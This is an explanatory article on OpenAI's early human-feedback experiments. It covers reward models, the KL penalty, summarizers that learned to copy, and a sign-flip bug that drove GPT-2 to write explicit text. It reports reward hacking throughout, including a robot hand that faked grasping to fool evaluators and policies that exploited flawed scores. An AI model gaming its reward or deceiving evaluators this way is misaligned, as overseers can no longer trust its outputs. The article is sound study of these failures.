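# Early reward hacking episodes in OpenAI's language-model feedback experiments, 2019–2021

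## How OpenAI trained language models on human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare several of the system's outputs, a second neural network learns to predict their preferences, and the system then trains on that network's scores. OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, applied the method to language models in two projects, published in September 2019 and September 2020. Both projects had successes, but the researchers also recorded failures in both: summarizers that learned to copy, a sign error that rewarded the worst text, and summaries that degenerated under heavy optimization. All of these failures occurred in nearly the same training setup.

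### Video clips and a robot hand, 2017

Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward, a number that measures how well an agent has done. For many tasks, nobody knows how to define that number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a way to learn the reward from people. Agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots without access to the game score or the robot task's built-in reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices to estimate the reward, while the agent trained on the network's current estimate.

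The method needed little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, so no human saw most of what it did.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp items but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The human evaluators saw a flat picture and approved. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. A better reward network would not have helped, because even one that predicted the evaluators' approval perfectly would have rewarded the trick.

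Christiano and colleagues found a different failure in Pong. When they trained the reward network only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The network had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximized that part.

The team then moved to language, because games and simulated robots could not capture the complexity of what people value. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the goal as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Other safety proposals the team had in mind also needed language, such as debate, in which AI systems argue a question in front of a human judge.

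### The training loop of 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so for any prompt x the model defines a probability for every possible output y. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule a *policy*. Ziegler and colleagues write ρ for the starting model and π for the policy they train, which begins as a copy of ρ.

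OpenAI trained the policy on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book in a given style, either "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". The other two involved summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (the CNN/Daily Mail dataset).

For each prompt, the model wrote four outputs, and a *labeler*, a paid worker recruited through the data-labeling company Scale AI, picked the best. Showing four outputs instead of two made better use of the labeler's time, since reading the prompt took the same time either way. The team first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the outputs changed during training. The main style models trained on 5,000 choices and the main summarizers on 60,000.

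These choices train the *reward model*, a second copy of GPT-2 with a new, randomly initialized final layer that produces a single number instead of token probabilities. The reward model reads the prompt and the output together, and the number at the last token is the score. Hugging Face explains this in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's released code. Ziegler and colleagues made only one pass over the labels to avoid overfitting to so little data.

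Then, to train the policy, the reward model scores each output the policy generates, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. One run used two million outputs, which is 400 for every human choice in the style tasks and about 33 in summarization, so for most purposes the reward model alone evaluated the policy's outputs.

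The researchers could collect all the labels before training the policy (*offline* data collection), or keep sending fresh outputs to the labelers during training and retrain the reward model as the labels came in (*online* collection). In an online run, they retrained the reward model 19 times after its initial training. As with Pong, the reason for retraining was that a policy writes text unlike anything the reward model learned from once it has changed a lot.

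In the second project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept this design but used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers compared two summaries at a time, and the policy started from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

### How the reward model learns

The reward model turns its scores into a prediction of the labeler's choice. It takes the exponential of each of the four scores, and an output's share of the total is its predicted probability of being the pick. Training then minimizes a *loss*, which is large when the model gave the actual pick a low probability. If b is the number of the output that the labeler chose, and E stands for the average over all labeled examples, the loss is

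loss(r) = −E( log( exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σ_i exp(r(x, y_i)) ) )

If the model gives one summary a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0, it predicts a 48% chance that the labeler will pick the higher-scoring one. The loss is 0.74 if the labeler picks that summary and 1.74 if the labeler picks any of the others. A model that scores all four the same has a loss of 1.39 whichever one the labeler picks.

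Equation 1 in Ziegler and colleagues' paper is missing a minus sign. Minimizing the loss as printed would push the probability of the chosen output towards zero and produce a reward model that favors whatever labelers rejected. The minus sign is present in the 2017 paper and in Stiennon and colleagues' paper, whose loss for two summaries is the same formula with two terms in the sum. The error was almost certainly only in the printed equation, because labelers preferred the trained sentiment policy to the untrained GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons, which would be unlikely with a reversed reward model. This error is separate from the sign error in the team's code.

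The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four scores would not change any prediction. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores so that the starting model's outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 2 therefore means that a text scored two standard deviations above GPT-2's average output, which doesn't establish that the text is good.

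### The KL penalty

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. Its full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives the output, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3. The penalty for that summary is then 0.3 points at β = 0.1, the value for news articles, and 0.09 points at β = 0.03, the value for Reddit posts.

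The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the human-labeled style tasks, the researchers chose a target divergence in advance, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, and used a small controller to adjust β by up to 2% at a time to hold the policy there.

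Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty:

- It acts as an entropy bonus, meaning that it pays the policy for spreading probability over many outputs.
- It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid.
- In the style tasks it is part of the task itself. Labelers judged style, and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence and for staying on topic.

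The researchers also trained policies without the penalty for straying from natural text, using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of the human labelers. With no penalty, the policy answered different prompts with the same string of exclamation marks and repeated words such as "easily" and "instantly". Adding a plain entropy bonus produced different gibberish. Both policies averaged a score of about +8.0, at which the classifier gives a 99.97% probability that a text is positive. Rewarding variety was evidently not enough by itself, and the penalty was mainly what kept the output from becoming gibberish.

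### What large and small β do

The policy that earns the highest possible average R has a simple form. Imagine that one output still had a higher R than another. Shifting a little probability towards it would raise the average, so at the optimum R must be equal for every output. Solving for π gives

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible outputs gives the actual probabilities. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) includes the derivation with this sum written out. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents the formula as a case of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the score as the evidence.

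To illustrate the effect of β, suppose the starting model writes an ordinary summary 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, with scores of 0 and 2 respectively. At β = 10, the optimal policy writes the odd summary 1.2% of the time. This rises to 7% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.2. As β shrinks, the policy moves further from the starting model, until a modest difference in score overrides almost everything that model learned about how people write.

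If the odd summary really is better, this is what the researchers want. But r is the reward model's score, so a mistaken two-point advantage gets the same exponential boost as a deserved one. The penalty limits how far the policy can move, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. It also doesn't rule out any text entirely, because language models usually give every token some probability above zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A bizarre text may have an extremely small probability, but a high enough score divided by a small enough β can make up for that.

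Summing the formula over all possible texts is infeasible, and PPO only approximates the optimum. When Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO's results with the optimum on the mock sentiment task, they found a significant gap after two million outputs, which longer training largely closed. More training can therefore lead a policy to exploit its reward model's mistakes more, even if β stays the same.

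### Where the objectives come apart

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the people who set up the score did not want. The policy need not understand the score or intend to cheat, because PPO makes whatever scored well more probable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of such problems, describes how objective functions, "or their implementation", can be "gamed" by solutions that are literally valid but miss the designer's intent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes this from reward *tampering*, where an agent bypasses or alters the mechanism that computes its reward. OpenAI's policies only wrote text and did not tamper with their reward.

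*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) later made the idea exact by defining a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. When all randomized policies are considered, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. Any learned score with errors can therefore be hacked by some policy, and whether this happens in an actual experiment depends on whether training reaches such a policy.

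In OpenAI's setup, the trained objective can differ from the intended one when labelers' choices don't match what the researchers want. This happened with the robot hand and, at least in part, with the summarizers that learned to copy. More labels of the same kind do not help, because they only make the reward model better at predicting the wrong choices.

Reward hacking can also arise from a mismatch between the labelers' choices and the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the fact that reward models can generalize badly even from correctly labeled data as a fundamental difficulty. The Pong agent that volleyed endlessly exploited one such mismatch, and the degenerate summaries of 2020 came from another. Collecting new labels on the policy's current outputs helps in this case, as does a larger KL penalty coefficient,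 β.

Finally, the code that runs can differ from the objective as designed. A policy trains on "the reward actually implemented", as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. Careful labelers and an accurate reward model therefore offer no protection if the program mishandles the score. The 2019 sign error was a failure of this kind.

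## 2019: the summarizers that learned to copy

Of the four tasks in OpenAI's 2019 project, the two summarization tasks needed the most human labor and gave the strangest results. Labelers nearly always preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues called their summarizers "smart copiers". They suggested that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that labelers may have used it as a quick test of quality.

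### The experiment

Both datasets pair each text with a human-written *reference summary*. In TL;DR (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), this is the Reddit poster's own summary of their post. In CNN/Daily Mail, it is the highlights the news site published with the article.

The researchers cut each text off at 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end, and let the policy continue for up to 75 tokens. They then cut the summary at a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens. During training, any summary without a line break in that range got a score of −1 instead of the reward model's score.

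The style tasks worked with 5,000 labels, and neither extra labels nor online collection made much difference to them. The main summarizers used 60,000 labels per dataset, and the researchers collected these online. A schedule fixed how many labels the system needed before the policy could train on its n-th summary:

l(n) = l₀ + (L − l₀) · (1 − (1 − n/N)²)

Here N is the number of summaries in a full run (two million), l₀ is the initial number of labels, and L is the final total. The squared term puts most of the labeling early. The schedule required three quarters of the labels collected during training by the halfway point, and the last quarter of the run added only about 6%. If the labelers fell behind, the policy's training paused. The researchers spaced the reward model's retrainings evenly by label count, so most of those came early too. Each retraining started from GPT-2 and made one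 pass through all the labels collected so far.

Some requests mixed two summaries from GPT-2 with two from the current policy, which let the researchers measure how often labelers chose one of the policy's summaries. The researchers also added these choices to the reward model's training data.

They then compared the main model with several alternatives:

- The *zero-shot model* is GPT-2 itself, with no training on the task.
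- The *supervised baseline* is GPT-2 after training to imitate the reference summaries. It used the full training set, which is much larger than 60,000 examples.
- The combined model started from the supervised baseline and then trained on 60,000 human choices.
- The offline model trained on 60,000 labels too, but all of them compared outputs of the zero-shot model.
- Two smaller online models trained on 15,000 and 30,000 labels.
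- *Lead-3* is a simple rule that copies the first three sentences of the source. The researchers cut its output to length as well, so it occasionally had only two sentences.

The main model never trained on a reference summary. Whatever it learned about summarizing came from GPT-2's original training and from the labelers.

### What the labelers preferred

For each comparison, the researchers had two models summarize the same 1,024 texts from the test set. Three labelers picked the better summary of each text, following the same instructions as in training. The table gives the share of texts for which a majority preferred the main model's summary.

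| Main model against | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Offline model | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000-label model | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000-label model | 79% | 47% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

The 774-million-parameter model beat the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts, but this is less impressive than it sounds because lead-3, which involves no learning, beat them on 97%. Lead-3 also beat the reference summaries on 89% of news articles, and labelers preferred it to the model on both datasets.

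With 1,024 texts, the standard error of a figure near 50% is about 1.6 points, so the preference for lead-3 was not due to chance in which texts the researchers drew. A second training run might still have produced a better or worse model, and repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. The results for models trained on fewer labels suggest that this variation was large. On Reddit posts, the labelers preferred the model trained on half as many labels 60% of the time, and on news articles they slightly preferred the one trained on a quarter as many.

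Ziegler and colleagues write in their introduction that labelers preferred online to offline training 71% of the time on TL;DR, but their table of results gives 64%. They don't explain the difference. Both figures favor online training, and the researchers also noticed that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

The models ranked quite differently on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts word overlap between a summary and the reference. Averaged over three versions of the score, the combined model came first on both datasets, with 12.5 on TL;DR and 31.6 on CNN/Daily Mail. The main model scored 11.2 and 28.7, below even the supervised baseline's 11.9 and 31.1. ROUGE is a crude measure, since a good summary can use different words from the reference, and it favors models trained on references. Its one advantage here is that it doesn't depend on the labelers whose choices trained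 the model.

Ziegler and colleagues report significant gains up to 60,000 labels on both datasets, but the ROUGE scores in their table rise steadily with more labels only for TL;DR. On news articles, the model trained on 15,000 labels scored 29.6, higher than the main model.

### What the model wrote

A summary that copies text from the source is *extractive*, and one that rephrases it is *abstractive*. The researchers measured copying by counting how many of a model's sentences appeared in the source, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. OpenAI's blog post gives the percentage of new sentences for each model, which is subtracted from 100 to get the copied share below. The last two columns show how many of 30 summaries were accurate.

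| | Copied sentences, TL;DR | Copied sentences, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Combined model | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Zero-shot model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 1% | 3% | – | – |

One of the news articles was about the Solar Impulse 2, an experimental plane flying around the world without fuel. Bad weather had extended a planned overnight stop in Chongqing, China, to two and a half weeks. The reference summary mentions the record attempt, the delay in China, and the aim of proving the power of renewable energy.

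The main model's summary copies the first two sentences of the article word for word, including the paragraph break between them. The third sentence would have exceeded the 75-token limit, so the simple lead-3 rule would probably have produced exactly the same text. For this article, training on 60,000 human choices appears to have given no improvement over that rule.

The other models wrote more freely and made mistakes. The zero-shot model wrongly gave the delay as two weeks. The combined model got the delay right but wrote that the team was taking turns flying the single-seat plane. According to the article, the team had more than 60 members, and only two pilots were taking turns.

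The main model varied where it copied from. Given an article about a new Google phone service, it skipped the opening sentence and copied the next two. To find out how systematic this was, the researchers picked out texts that begin with an uninformative preamble. They used Reddit posts that start with a word such as "hi", "hello" or "okay", and news articles with a colon in the first three words, which usually open with a label such as "Winner:".

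The main model began 28.3% of its summaries of Reddit posts with the first three words of the source, but did so for only 0.2% of the 3,762 posts with a preamble. For news articles, the rate was 77.6% overall and 1.4% for the 297 articles with a preamble.

The zero-shot model also avoided copying useless openings, so the trained model's avoidance of them doesn't show that the labelers taught it to recognize them. The zero-shot model copied the first three words of 10.4% of all news articles but 1.0% of those with a preamble. That 1.0% amounts to about three copied preambles, compared with about four after training. Training may have only increased copying in the places where GPT-2 already copied. Ziegler and colleagues similarly could not establish that the reward model had learned anything smarter than to reward copying.

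### The advantage of copying

The accuracy figures come from the researchers' own reading. They counted a summary as accurate if it made only statements that the source supported. (Their text puts the main model's accuracy at 90% and 95%, but the counts in their table work out to 87% and 97%.)

Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the gaps are large. Even on news articles, where the alternatives did best, chance would rarely produce a difference between 29 and 20 correct. On Reddit posts, only 8 of the supervised baseline's 30 summaries were accurate. It summarized one post as "10/10 would watch again" when the post was a long complaint about how bad a television series had become in its final season.

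According to Ziegler and colleagues, the models that paraphrased often made false statements by swapping names or merging sentences. They point out that other summarizers of the time had the same problem, and that Kryściński and colleagues had found inconsistencies in 30% of the outputs of the supervised models they tested. Because of these errors, the researchers did not switch to the combined model, even though it was more abstractive and had the best ROUGE scores.

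Copying can still produce a false summary. Another Reddit post, about a discrepancy in an election count, used "E.g." to introduce an invented example in which a machine records 120 votes and officials report 100. The main model copied the example without the "E.g.", so its summary presents a hypothetical case as something that happened.

A copied summary can also be accurate but leave out important information. An article about two boxers preparing for a fight reported that one had released a picture of himself holding a weight with his head, and that the actor Mark Wahlberg had visited the other. The reference summary mentions both. The main model omitted both and copied the article's first two sentences, which cover the intensity of the training and one boxer's extravagant lifestyle.

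### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

Some summarizers of the time had a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source. OpenAI's model did not, so its copying must have come from training.

One explanation from Ziegler and colleagues is that the labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying. When the zero-shot model occasionally copied a sentence, the result was accurate. Labelers therefore tended to choose summaries with copied sentences, the reward model learned to score them higher, and PPO made them more probable. The researchers say the model "degenerated to copying" but at least did not lie.

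A mild preference for copying among the labelers may have been enough to produce near-total copying by the policy. The optimal policy is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β), so if one kind of output scores d points higher than another, training multiplies its odds by exp(d/β). On news articles, the share of copied sentences rose from 8.3% to 97.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 430. At β = 0.1, that requires an advantage of only about 0.6 points, where one point is a standard deviation of the scores of GPT-2's own outputs. On Reddit posts, where β was 0.03, an advantage of about 0.12 points would have been enough to raise the share from 3.7% to 71%. These estimates are rough, because they treat sentences as whole summaries and PPO only approximates the optimum.

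If this explanation were complete, the labelers would have done nothing wrong. They rewarded accuracy, as the researchers had asked, and the policy learned to copy because copying was the most reliable way to be accurate.

But accuracy does not explain why the labelers preferred both the main model and lead-3 to the reference summaries. In OpenAI's blog post, the researchers write that they themselves found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. If so, labelers had no reason to reject the references as inaccurate, and any who also cared about the message had grounds to prefer them.

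### Copying as a quick test

To check a paraphrase, a labeler has to read the source and compare the meaning. Recognizing a copied sentence is much faster, and a copied sentence is probably accurate. In its post, OpenAI suggests that the labelers wanted to work as quickly as possible and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The paper more cautiously attributes the habit of selecting copies to "some labelers".

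The preference results give this explanation some support that the researchers don't mention. On Reddit posts, the main model beat the reference summaries 96% of the time and the supervised baseline 97% of the time. Labelers who were checking for accuracy should have treated accurate human summaries much better than the supervised baseline's, which were accurate in only 8 cases out of 30. On news articles, the references did slightly worse than the supervised baseline, beating the main model 16% of the time compared with 20%. Lead-3 beat both at the same rates, 97% on Reddit posts and 89% on news articles. The labelers seem to have rejected paraphrases at about the same rate whether a person or an unreliable model had written them.

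Another possible cause of this pattern is that many of the reference summaries were bad. For a long and heartfelt post about a musician, the reference reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could prefer another summary to this one without relying on a shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues re-examined the news references in 2020 and found that they often omitted key points or added outside information, so the labelers' preference for lead-3 was more reasonable than it had seemed in 2019.

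The labelers must also have judged the summaries on something besides copying. On news articles, the main model copied 98% of its sentences, almost as extractive as lead-3. A labeler who checked only for copying would have chosen between them more or less at random, yet the labelers preferred lead-3 60% of the time. Perhaps they noticed that news articles put the main facts first, or perhaps they just liked a summary that began where the article did.

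Ziegler and colleagues inferred the shortcut from these results. They do not report how long labelers spent on each choice or what reasons they gave, and either would have tested the idea more directly. The two explanations are compatible, because copying is a useful shortcut when copied text is usually accurate. Both probably contributed, but the published data do not show how much each mattered.

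### What the instructions asked for

According to OpenAI's post, the researchers had "only asked them to ensure accuracy", but the instructions, which Ziegler and colleagues print in an appendix, included other criteria. They describe a good summary as one that is useful, accurately states the important points, and makes sense on its own. A bad summary includes information that isn't in the text or, for news articles, quotations that don't appear verbatim in the article.

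The labelers therefore had grounds to reject some copied summaries, even without a rule against copying. The boxing summary, for instance, is accurate but omits important points. A labeler who chose it because it was copied would have been ignoring part of the instructions, so the shortcut departed further from the task than OpenAI's post implies.

The instructions were lopsided, though, in a way that supports both explanations. All the faults they listed concern material that isn't in the source, so a summary made entirely of copied sentences is almost certain to avoid them. The list of faults doesn't include leaving out the main point. Usefulness and importance appear only among the virtues and take judgment to assess, so a labeler in a hurry could check for the faults and guess at the rest. On news articles, the rule about quotations favored copying outright. That may partly explain why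 the model copied more there, although GPT-2 already copied about twice as much on news as on Reddit before any training.

The researchers also sent Scale AI about 100 example comparisons, so the printed instructions are not a complete record of what the labelers knew. The examples may explain why Ziegler and colleagues write that labelers were told to penalize redundancy, which the printed instructions don't mention.

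### Quality control in half an hour

Online training kept changing the policy, so labelers typically had to return their choices within about 30 minutes of the system generating the summaries. Scale AI had to adjust its usual quality checks to meet this deadline.

Scale AI first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers. When several of them agreed on the best of four summaries, the company kept that query as a benchmark. It mixed the benchmarks into the ordinary work of its freelance labelers, tracked how each person did on them, and dropped those who did badly. Occasionally it compared the results with a small number of labels from the researchers.

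These checks were poorly suited to catching a preference for copying. The benchmarks all used output from the zero-shot model, which seldom copied, so they rarely showed how a freelancer would choose between a copied summary and a paraphrase. As the policy changed, the real queries came to look different from the benchmarks, so a freelancer could in principle have taken care over the benchmarks and rushed the rest. The correct answer to a benchmark was whatever the trusted labelers had agreed on. If they also favored copied text, the checks would have kept freelancers who shared that preference and removed some who didn't.

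The researchers knew that labelers could get past such checks. They had stopped using ratings from 1 to 10 partly because, if most scores fell on a few values such as 7 and 8, labelers could pass the filter with a simple strategy.

The speed of online data collection made these problems worse. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished. They blame their failure to detect and penalize copying on how hard it was to control label quality online. The offline model can't be used to test whether slower labeling would have prevented the copying, because the researchers collected its labels through the same fast process, which they had chosen because they expected online collection to be crucial.

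The researchers measured the quality of the labels only afterwards. During data collection, 5% of the queries had each received answers from five different labelers. Two researchers then answered 100 of these queries themselves. The table shows how often two people chose the same one of the four outputs.

| | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
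| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The paper's main text misstates how often researchers and labelers agreed. It gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR, but in the table those are the figures for agreement between two labelers. For TL;DR, the mistake makes the labelers look closer to the researchers than they were. The correct figure is 38%, which is only about a third of the way from random choice to the rate at which the researchers agreed with each other.

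On Reddit summaries, the labelers also agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, while on sentiment they agreed more often with the researchers. This would be expected if the labelers shared a standard for summaries that the researchers did not. It is weak evidence for the copying shortcut, however, because the margins of error are wide and the 100 queries contained only outputs of the zero-shot model, which copied about 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts.

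Some disagreement was unavoidable, since even the researchers agreed on the best Reddit summary only 61% of the time. All four options often had flaws, and a labeler had to decide, for example, whether a missing point was worse than a clumsy sentence. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real. The researchers also planned to collect labels in large batches between training runs, which would leave more time to check them.

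### Judging a model with the labelers who trained it

The final comparisons used labelers from the same company as in training, with the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the reward model learned to predict the labelers' choices and that the policy learned to produce what the reward model scores highly, but not that those choices reflect what the researchers care about.

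Ordinary noise in the labels would mostly make two models harder to tell apart. A consistent habit among labelers is more dangerous, because training pushes the policy towards whatever they favor. If they favor copied sentences, the policy learns to copy, and the same habit then raises its win rate in the evaluation. Testing on new articles can reveal whether a model has memorized its training texts, but it does not solve this problem, because the labelers bring the same habits to every article.

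The comparison with lead-3 was especially useful because the other comparisons showed no sign of a problem. The main model beat the zero-shot model, the supervised baseline and the reference summaries 80% to 97% of the time. But it lost to lead-3, which only copies the first three sentences, and this suggests that the labelers were rewarding something much simpler than good summarizing.

In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah wrote that he particularly liked the project's use of human evaluation, which he thought was significantly more robust than any automated system. That is a fair criticism of ROUGE, which doesn't measure whether a summary is true. But this model had been trained on the labelers' judgments, so they were a less trustworthy test of it than of a model that had never trained on them.

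The researchers could have relied on their own judgments instead, and they routinely did during the project, because they knew they would try to do the task honestly. But they were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results of those judgments, and the only ones in the paper are the accuracy counts. For everything else, they printed sample summaries from each model so that readers could judge for themselves.

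## 2019: the sign error that rewarded the worst text

The sentiment task went much better than summarization in the published experiments. In one example, three people walk up to a police counter, and the trained policy continues the scene by having the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them". But in another sentiment run during the project, a bug reversed the reward, so the policy was trained to produce whatever the labelers most disliked. By the end of the run, it wrote only sexually explicit text.

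### The incident

Ziegler and colleagues describe the incident in one paragraph, under the heading "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior", and OpenAI's blog post repeats it almost word for word. A refactor, which reorganizes code and should leave its behavior unchanged, introduced a bug that "flipped the sign of the reward". They write that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy trained towards negative sentiment and still wrote natural language.

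The model wrote explicit text rather than merely sad text because of a rule in the labelers' instructions. Labelers were to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, but if one contained "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content", they should "treat it as strongly negative" and not choose it "even if it expresses a positive attitude". They could still choose a sad continuation if the other three were sadder, but they were never supposed to choose an explicit one. This put explicit text at the bottom of the scale, which the bug reversed.

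The model "quickly learned to output only content of this form", even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

### What each combination of signs does

The correct reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, r − β·K, where K is log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ), the log ratio whose average is the KL divergence. Each term can be positive or negative, which gives four possible rewards, and leaving out the penalty gives a fifth.

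| Reward that the policy trains on | What earns a high reward | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| r − β·K | High scores, natural language | Fluent and cheerful |
| r | High scores only | Gibberish |
| r + β·K | High scores, unnatural language | Gibberish |
| −r + β·K | Low scores, unnatural language | Gibberish |
| −r − β·K | Low scores, natural language | Fluent and as bad as possible |

Ziegler and colleagues tested the second case with a sentiment classifier. They print continuations of three book excerpts: one about a woman's love for a man, one from an argument, and one in which someone wonders whether a man was really on an aircraft that exploded. The policy trained without a penalty continued all three with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The version with an entropy bonus varied its output a little more, adding names such as Liam and Chloe and the phrase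 "Love this ride".

Reversing the whole reward, the fourth case, is worse than removing the penalty because it rewards the policy for moving away from natural language. A policy that always writes the same output y has K = −log ρ(y|x), so the bonus is larger when the starting model was less likely to write y. Continuations in the style tasks were 24 tokens long, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A string of 24 random tokens therefore has an average log-probability of about −260 or lower. At β = 0.15, the starting value that Hugging Face lists for the style tasks, always writing such a string would earn a bonus of at least 39 points, far more than the scores, which were usually a few points.

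The controller that adjusted β would have made this worse. It raised β whenever the divergence exceeded the target, to strengthen the penalty. With the penalty turned into a bonus, a higher β would have increased the divergence further. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that later practice mostly returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term.

In the last case, only the score has the wrong sign. The penalty works as it should, and the optimal policy is the one from the usual formula with a minus sign in the exponent:

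π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( −r(x, y) / β )

This must be what OpenAI's model trained on, although the researchers' wording is easy to misread. If "the reward" meant only the reward model's score, flipping both it and the penalty would give −r + β·K, and the model would have produced gibberish. Their account makes sense if the first flip reversed the entire reward, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign. The final objective would then be the same as if the bug had reversed only the reward model's score.

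### A numerical example

Suppose the starting model writes a cheerful continuation of a prompt 30% of the time, a neutral one 69.9% of the time, and an explicit one 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these +1, 0 and −4 respectively, and β is 0.5.

Correct training multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β). The cheerful continuation becomes 0.30 × e² ≈ 2.217, the neutral one stays at 0.699, and the explicit one becomes 0.001 × e⁻⁸, which is almost zero. Dividing each by the total of 2.916 gives the new probabilities. Reversing the score changes the sign of the exponents, so the cheerful continuation falls to 0.30 × e⁻² ≈ 0.041, the explicit one rises to 0.001 × e⁸ ≈ 2.981, and the total is 3.721.

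| Continuation | Score | Starting model | Correct training | Double flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | +1 | 30% | 76% | 1% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69.9% | 24% | 19% |
| Explicit | −4 | 0.1% | about 0.00001% | 80% |

The explicit continuation starts out 300 times less likely than the cheerful one and ends up more than 70 times as likely. Its score is further from zero, and the exponential magnifies that difference.

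The same arithmetic explains why the model settled on explicit text rather than sad text, which is surely more common in novels. If a sad continuation scores −2, then at β = 0.5 the reversed reward multiplies the odds of explicit text relative to sad text by e⁴, or about 55, so sad text would still dominate if it had been 100 times as common. At β = 0.15 the factor is about 600,000, so the rarity of explicit text hardly matters.

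The KL penalty was unlikely to prevent this. If a policy writes only one kind of text but keeps the starting model's proportions within that kind, its KL divergence is the negative natural logarithm of how often the starting model wrote that kind. For text that appeared once in a thousand continuations, the divergence is 6.9 nats. The researchers' target for the published sentiment models was 10 nats, which would allow a policy to write only a kind of text that the starting model produced once in 22,000 continuations. OpenAI did not publish how often its starting model wrote explicit text, but that model had trained on a large collection of books, and one of its printed continuations already mentions a "sexy little dress".

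A KL divergence of 10 nats could equally well describe a cheerful model or an obscene one. The post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* makes a similar point from intuition. It argues that the KL term mostly works at the level of sentences, making random gibberish less likely but leaving room for bad behavior in well-written paragraphs.

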